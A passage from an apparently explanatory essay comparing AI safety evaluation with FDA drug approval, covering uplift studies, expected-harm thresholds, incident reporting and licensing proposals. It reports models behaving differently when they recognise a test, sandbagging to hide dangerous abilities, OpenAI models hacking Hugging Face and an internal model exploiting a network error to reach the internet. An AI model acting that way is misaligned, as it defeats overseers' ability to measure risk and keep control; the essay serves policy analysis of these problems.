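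U = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

A ratio of 1 means the model adds nothing. The model-only group, which has no counterpart in drug trials, shows whether the people contributed anything or just passed on the model's output.

Vaccaro and colleagues also list published studies, all of models from 2025 or earlier. These are some of the results:

| Task | Participants | U |
|---|---|---|
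| Draft plans to acquire a biological weapon, with Claude Opus 4 | Not given | 2.5 (significant) |
| The same, with Claude Sonnet 4 | Not given | 1.7 (not significant) |
| Plan biological attacks | 15 teams | 0.94 (not significant) |
| Research tasks for creating a biological threat, in an OpenAI study | 100 people, 25 per group | 1.15 (not significant) |

Most of these studies were too small to be reassuring. Like FDA with safety data, Vaccaro and colleagues consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm. They want studies to have at least 95% power to detect the smallest worrying uplift, for example a ratio of 5. If 2% of people complete a task without AI and 10% with it, reaching that power takes about 220 people in each group.

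With subjective scores for quality, the ratio depends on where the scale starts. Such scores have the same flaw as a refusal threshold, although Vaccaro and colleagues think the ratio makes them comparable with other measures. If plans average 2 points without AI and 4 with it on a scale from 1 to 5, U is 2. On a scale from 0 to 4, the same plans average 1 and 3, and U is 3. Counting the people who complete a task avoids this, but a ratio of 10 could still mean a rise from 5% to 50% or from one in a million to ten in a million.

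If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody does with it, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign of a new capability that needs the closest scrutiny, but in a small study the result may be due to chance. One study they list had eight people per group, and if none of eight people succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 31%.

Researchers also can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use safer tasks that need similar skills. The effect on a substitute may differ from the effect on the outcome that matters, as it did with HDL cholesterol in the torcetrapib trial. In their appendix, Vaccaro and colleagues would accept a safer task whose uplift has a correlation of 0.25 with uplift on the dangerous task, which would explain only about 6% of the variation in the dangerous task's uplift.

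### Thresholds based on expected harm

Even a large uplift does little damage if hardly anyone attempts the crime. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, therefore estimate, for each type of attack,

expected harm per year = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

The method is to estimate the expected harm with and without AI, add up the differences, and adjust the total for how widely the company releases the model. Suppose that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, succeed in 2% of them and do $1 million of damage each time. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If an AI model doubles the attempts and raises the success rate to 5%, the harm rises to $100 million, so the model adds $80 million. If restricting the model to vetted customers removes 95% of the added harm, $4 million remains.

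Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model with the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would cause $67.9 billion of additional harm a year. To keep the harm below $1 billion, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public-access level. The researchers stress that the calculation is illustrative. It starts from an estimate of global cybercrime damage that could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and many of the other inputs are their own judgements. The $1 billion limit comes from laws about single incidents, while the estimate covers a whole year.

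The estimate also leaves out benefit, because it assumes that AI doesn't help defenders. About 73% of the harm comes from phishing and other common crimes, where Anterola and colleagues think defensive AI is most mature. Even if defenders prevented all of that harm, about $18 billion would remain. But a regulator who used this threshold alone would judge AI the way the FDA judged drugs under the 1938 law, on safety without considering benefit.

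For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to give a number. An attack needs several steps to succeed in sequence, and information from an AI may help little with the physical ones. If six steps each have a 50% chance of success, the whole attack has a 1.6% chance, and making one step certain raises this to only 3.1%.

They also propose a simpler trigger for stricter safeguards, which is whether a model can ever complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. They require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero so that one lucky run can't trigger the safeguards, but with the type of interval they chose, a single success always puts it above zero. The number of runs matters more than this requirement, because a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of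 failing all ten.

### Models that recognise a test

A drug acts the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial. AI models, however, sometimes produce text identifying their situation as a likely test, and they may behave differently when they do. Blinding controls for the expectations of patients and doctors, so it doesn't prevent this change in the product itself.

Suppose a model behaves harmfully in 2% of the tasks it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 90% of tests and 10% of real tasks as tests, testers will measure a harm rate of 0.2%, while the rate in real use is 1.8%. Running more tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

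Comparisons between versions of a model have the same problem. If a new version recognises 99% of tests instead of 90%, and nothing else changes, the measured rate falls to 0.02% while the rate in real use stays at 1.8%. A version that does better in tests may be safer or just better at recognising them.

Tests of ability can also mislead. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that models can "sandbag" by deliberately underperforming or refusing during an evaluation, which hides dangerous abilities that may appear after release. If a model did this in an uplift study, U would be too low.

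Testers can look in a model's output for signs that it recognises a test, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. More realistic scenarios would help, though testers also need to check what models do in ordinary use.

### New versions, bystanders and incident reports

A drug's active molecule stays the same after approval, so old safety data remain useful, but a developer can change a model, its instructions or its safety filters at any time. Vaccaro and colleagues note that studies with people can take months, while models advance from week to week. They suggest predicting a new version's uplift from its benchmark scores and repeating the human study only as a spot check or when the prediction exceeds a limit. There are still too few uplift studies to make these predictions reliable.

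Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes a US bill that would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Audits on a fixed schedule could miss several versions. Tying reviews to the size of a change would be closer to how regulators treat a new drug.

Another difference is that AI models can harm people who don't use them, whereas most drug side effects affect the patient, who agreed to take the drug and may benefit from it. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that lawmakers introduced one bill after OpenAI's models hacked the AI startup Hugging Face without anyone intending it. A safety analysis that covers only a model's users would miss such victims, much as a drug trial would miss people who catch a resistant infection from a patient treated with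 antibiotics.

Surveillance after release fits AI well. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on incident reporting for the most powerful models, according to *Regulating the Frontier*, a report from the American think tank AEI. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. In October, 400 scientists called for companies to make AI breaches public, according to Nichols (2026) in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*. Publishing the details of a breach can help other attackers, which is rarely a problem with reports of drug reactions.

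An AI company that runs a model on its own computers has two advantages over a drug maker. It can count how often people use the model and so turn incidents into rates, whereas voluntary reports of drug reactions come without a reliable count of patients. It can also withdraw the model at once. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) announces a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. Neither advantage applies to a model that anyone can download, because nobody can reliably count its use or recall the copies.

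### Should AI models need a licence?

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued in October 2026 that AI companies should have to prove to a regulator that a product is safe before they release it. IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes him as saying that convincing the FDA about a new drug takes about a billion dollars of work, and that AI should face at least that requirement.

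The main argument for licensing is that it puts the burden of proof on the company, which knows most about the model and profits from releasing it. Drug law moved that burden to companies only after disasters. Shah and colleagues argue that developers can't wait for the most severe AI harms to happen before deciding how to prevent them. A voluntary review is a weaker protection. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, described one in July whose process and scope were still unclear.

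Several proposals would go further:

- The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, published on 4 December 2026, would require independent safety tests before anyone uses or deploys systems that pose such risks, and would ban the most dangerous ones.
- A Senate draft would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
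- Anthropic's reported draft would limit government action to imminent, catastrophic risks. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) quotes critics who say this lets companies decide how many deaths are acceptable.
- Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, wants a standards body modelled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers, to vet models before release (Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*).

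Lorica (2026), a self-described sceptic of new rules, raises a practical objection in the commentary *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, expecting government agencies to struggle to hire enough people who understand these systems. Private testers could fill the gap, but if the labs paid them, they might be too lenient, as credit rating agencies were before the financial crisis. Lorica prefers something like Underwriters Laboratories, which uses independent standards to test how products fail. A billion-dollar approval process would also favour the largest companies, and a delay would harm people whom a better model could have helped.

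Timing is another problem. Drug regulators can concentrate on the date of sale because few people take a drug before then, but an AI model can do damage before release, inside the company that builds it. Lorica cites an internal OpenAI model that exploited a network error in September and gained limited access to the internet. A licence required only for public release would come too late to prevent this, which is a good reason for the Future of Life Institute's proposal to cover use as well as deployment.

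Hinton's comparison also leaves out how FDA weighs benefit against harm. The agency approves drugs that it knows will injure some patients when it judges that the benefits for a stated use are greater. A general-purpose model has no single stated use, so a regulator can't name one efficacy endpoint or decide how much harm is acceptable in return. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) borrows from nuclear and biological safety instead. Government agencies would define hazard levels, each with its own safeguards, and independent examiners would check that companies followed them. This approach requires no estimate of benefit, so it can't show whether the harm a safeguard prevents outweighs the benefit lost.

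Drug-style approval is much more workable for an AI product with a narrow purpose than for a general-purpose model. The maker of a tool for clinics could specify the benefit, compare the tool with ordinary care and follow enough patients to detect serious harm. Regulators could set safeguards for the underlying general-purpose model by hazard level and require a new review when its abilities or the people with access to it change substantially.
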